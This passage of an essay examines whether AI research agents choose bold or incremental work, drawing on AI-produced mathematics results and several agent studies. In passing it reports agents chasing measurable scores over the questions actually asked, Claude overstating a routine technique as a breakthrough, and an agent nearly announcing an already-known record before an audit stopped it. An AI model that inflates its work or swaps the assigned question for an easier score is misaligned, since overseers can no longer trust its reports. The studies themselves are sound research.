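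Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that refute a general claim) made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. A higher share might be expected from AI, because a computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching. The proportion was similar in October, when OpenAI released results on 372 problems in one day: 21% were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). In all, 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases.

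The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, discussed in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

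Other solutions used known ideas in surprising places. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found that trick in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". So combining old ideas can also be bold, and neither example looks like the work of an AI that only makes small adjustments to the best existing method.

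### Who took the risk

An AI instance assigned to prove the Unique Games Conjecture can't choose an easier project. OpenAI selected the problems and paid for the computing. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, solved the Riemann hypothesis in November, working with the company's internal Claude models. These results show that the models are highly capable and that those directing them were willing to try hard problems. They are much weaker evidence of which problems the models would have chosen for themselves.

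OpenAI's gamble resembled project B, the odd idea with a one in ten chance of success. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, or 9.3%. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each result. A mathematician who spent three years on one of these problems would probably end up without a result, but a company that tries thousands can expect some successes.

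The model still had to choose an approach to each problem, and an unusual proof suggests that it would depart from familiar methods. We would need to see its failed attempts to judge how readily it did so, but OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten problems. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model tried strange ideas early or only after every conventional approach had failed. djbinder's count also leaves out how often companies tried and failed to solve the other 68 problems.

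Unreported failures make AI research in general harder to judge. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can send many AI-written papers to a conference and mention only those that are accepted. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, avoided this by reporting five runs in a row, in which the AI chose its own question. All five produced papers that AI reviewers rated at or near the standard of a workshop, which is less selective than a main conference. In earlier trials, however, changes to the one or two sentences describing the research area had coincided with large shifts in the questions, so a person can influence how bold a question is without choosing it.

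*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that had to find its own open problem in mathematics or a related field, with an answer that a program could check. It chose one that many other agents were already working on. The agent took the record to be 215, but others had raised it from 216 to 223 in the previous five weeks. An audit step in the software caught the mistake before the agent could announce a discovery that was already public. The run cost $9.86 and produced nothing new. This is only one example, but it shows that an agent with a free choice and almost nothing to lose can still end up on a crowded problem.

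### What cheap checking explains

Unlike most sciences, mathematics has many results that software can check with little effort. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with a complete proof verified by Lean, a proof-checking program. If each of the 4,000 attempts had produced a plausible answer and an expert had needed two days to check each one, the checking would have taken that person about 36 years of work. When a program can reject the wrong answers, it is practical for a principal to try problems with a low chance of success.

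Checking is a serious bottleneck elsewhere. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, groups of agents took a few weeks to produce work that the researchers estimated would take them months to review. AI referees don't fully solve this. In the society of 936 agents, referees that only read the papers caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor who turned the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data could tell which ones mattered. Of 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a paper's main conclusion.

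Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Software also scored the work of Zhong and colleagues' agents, and they still spent most of their time on small adjustments. Their goal was a higher test score, which rises a little with each adjustment, whereas adjusting a known argument rarely proves a famous conjecture. A conjecture therefore works like a reward given only for results above a high pass mark, which favours riskier projects than a reward for every improvement. In mathematics, people had set the pass mark by choosing the problems.

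Agents working toward a score can still find good ideas. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, on electrical power grids, Claude Opus raised its gain from 64.4% to 91.0% when new instructions led it to rebuild the training around the physical laws that govern circuits. The strength of the model may matter too, since the systems that produced the mathematical results were probably stronger than these agents.

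Checking that a result is correct also doesn't reveal what is new about it. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes mathematicians trying to extract a readable argument from a verified proof that nobody yet understands. Until they succeed, other researchers can rely on the theorem but can't use whatever new ideas the proof contains.

### Caution or inability

An agent that can't tell new ideas from standard ones will appear conservative whatever its incentives are, because it has no reason to look for bolder work if it already considers its own bold. Zhong and colleagues found signs of this in Claude, which in several runs described a standard way of gradually reducing the size of a model's learning steps as a creative breakthrough.

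Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked eight models to choose between ready-made research ideas rather than invent their own. The models saw 80 pairs of possible next steps for recent machine-learning projects, each pair in both orders. One step in each pair came from the project's own authors and the other from a similar paper. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' step both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing, and the other step both times in 15.0% to 36.2%.

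In 35 of these 169 consistent disagreements, the models' choice looks incremental: they passed over a new method or application in favour of scaling up the existing work or extending it to new settings. But the largest group, 55 cases, involved a trade-off between new methods and better data or tools, and the models sometimes preferred one and sometimes the other. Ten people who took a shorter version of the test chose the authors' step only 61% of the time, so disagreeing with the authors isn't necessarily poor judgement. Nobody rated how likely each step was to fail, so the study can't show whether the models were avoiding risk.

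A better way to separate habit from inability is to change an agent's conditions without changing its model. If the work becomes bolder and succeeds, the model already had the ability. MIRA-AC, the agent trained on its best result so far, doesn't qualify because training changed the model too. Zhong and colleagues came closer by changing only the instructions. They told agents to search the scientific literature, act as a "crazy research scientist" who despises tuning, and put ambitious experiments first. They also gave agents an hourly checklist to assess whether they were being creative or just adjusting settings.

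| Gain over the published result | Opus, original instructions | Opus, bold instructions | Codex, original instructions | Codex, bold instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tests | 10.4% | 20.1% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Best test | 64.4% | 91.0% | 15.4% | 42.7% |
| Worst test | −3.8% | −0.6% | −2.8% | −12.8% |

Average gains nearly doubled for both agents with the bold instructions, so inability does not fully explain their earlier narrowness. Opus's best result came from the power-grid test, where it had mostly adjusted settings under the original instructions. On the same test, Codex went from a gain of 4.6% to a loss of 12.8%. Codex did worse with the bold instructions on 8 of the 20 tests, and its results became more spread out, as we would expect if it was taking more risks. Results vary between runs, so some of that spread may be luck.

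Besides encouraging boldness, the new instructions told the agents to read more and to keep the graphics chips busy, either of which could have raised the scores. Zhong and colleagues add that even with the bold instructions, most of the gains came from engineering. The experiment is good evidence that the agents could do better work than they did by default, but weaker evidence that caution had been holding them back.

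Du and Chung (2026) tested persistence in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They used Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions and publish papers for one another. A supervising agent made the others commit to a project for a fixed period, and each agent periodically had to stop and consider whether a human researcher would find its work important. The agents received the main question of a recent conference paper but not its findings, and Du and Chung counted how many of those findings the agents rediscovered.

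On a task about whether a game-playing AI makes plans, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings. Without the supervisor and the pauses, they rediscovered 57.9% and moved on from projects sooner. The agents ran on the same models in both versions, so part of the shortfall came from giving up too early. But GPT-5.5 wrote all the reflections during the pauses, even for agents that ran on other models. Removing the pauses also removed another model's input for those agents, and Du and Chung did not test these two changes separately.

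Even with this help, agents drifted towards questions whose answers were easy to measure. When asked to explain how a network remembers and forgets, they often worked on improving its memory instead, because that gave them a score to follow. They could still find something new, though. In a study of how one model can pass a trait to another through unrelated data, they discovered a way to restore the effect when it failed.

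The agents' judgement about what to study was weaker. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The author complained that they dealt with minor details that would reveal little about how the AI plans. Making agents stick with such proposals for longer would not make the proposals more useful.
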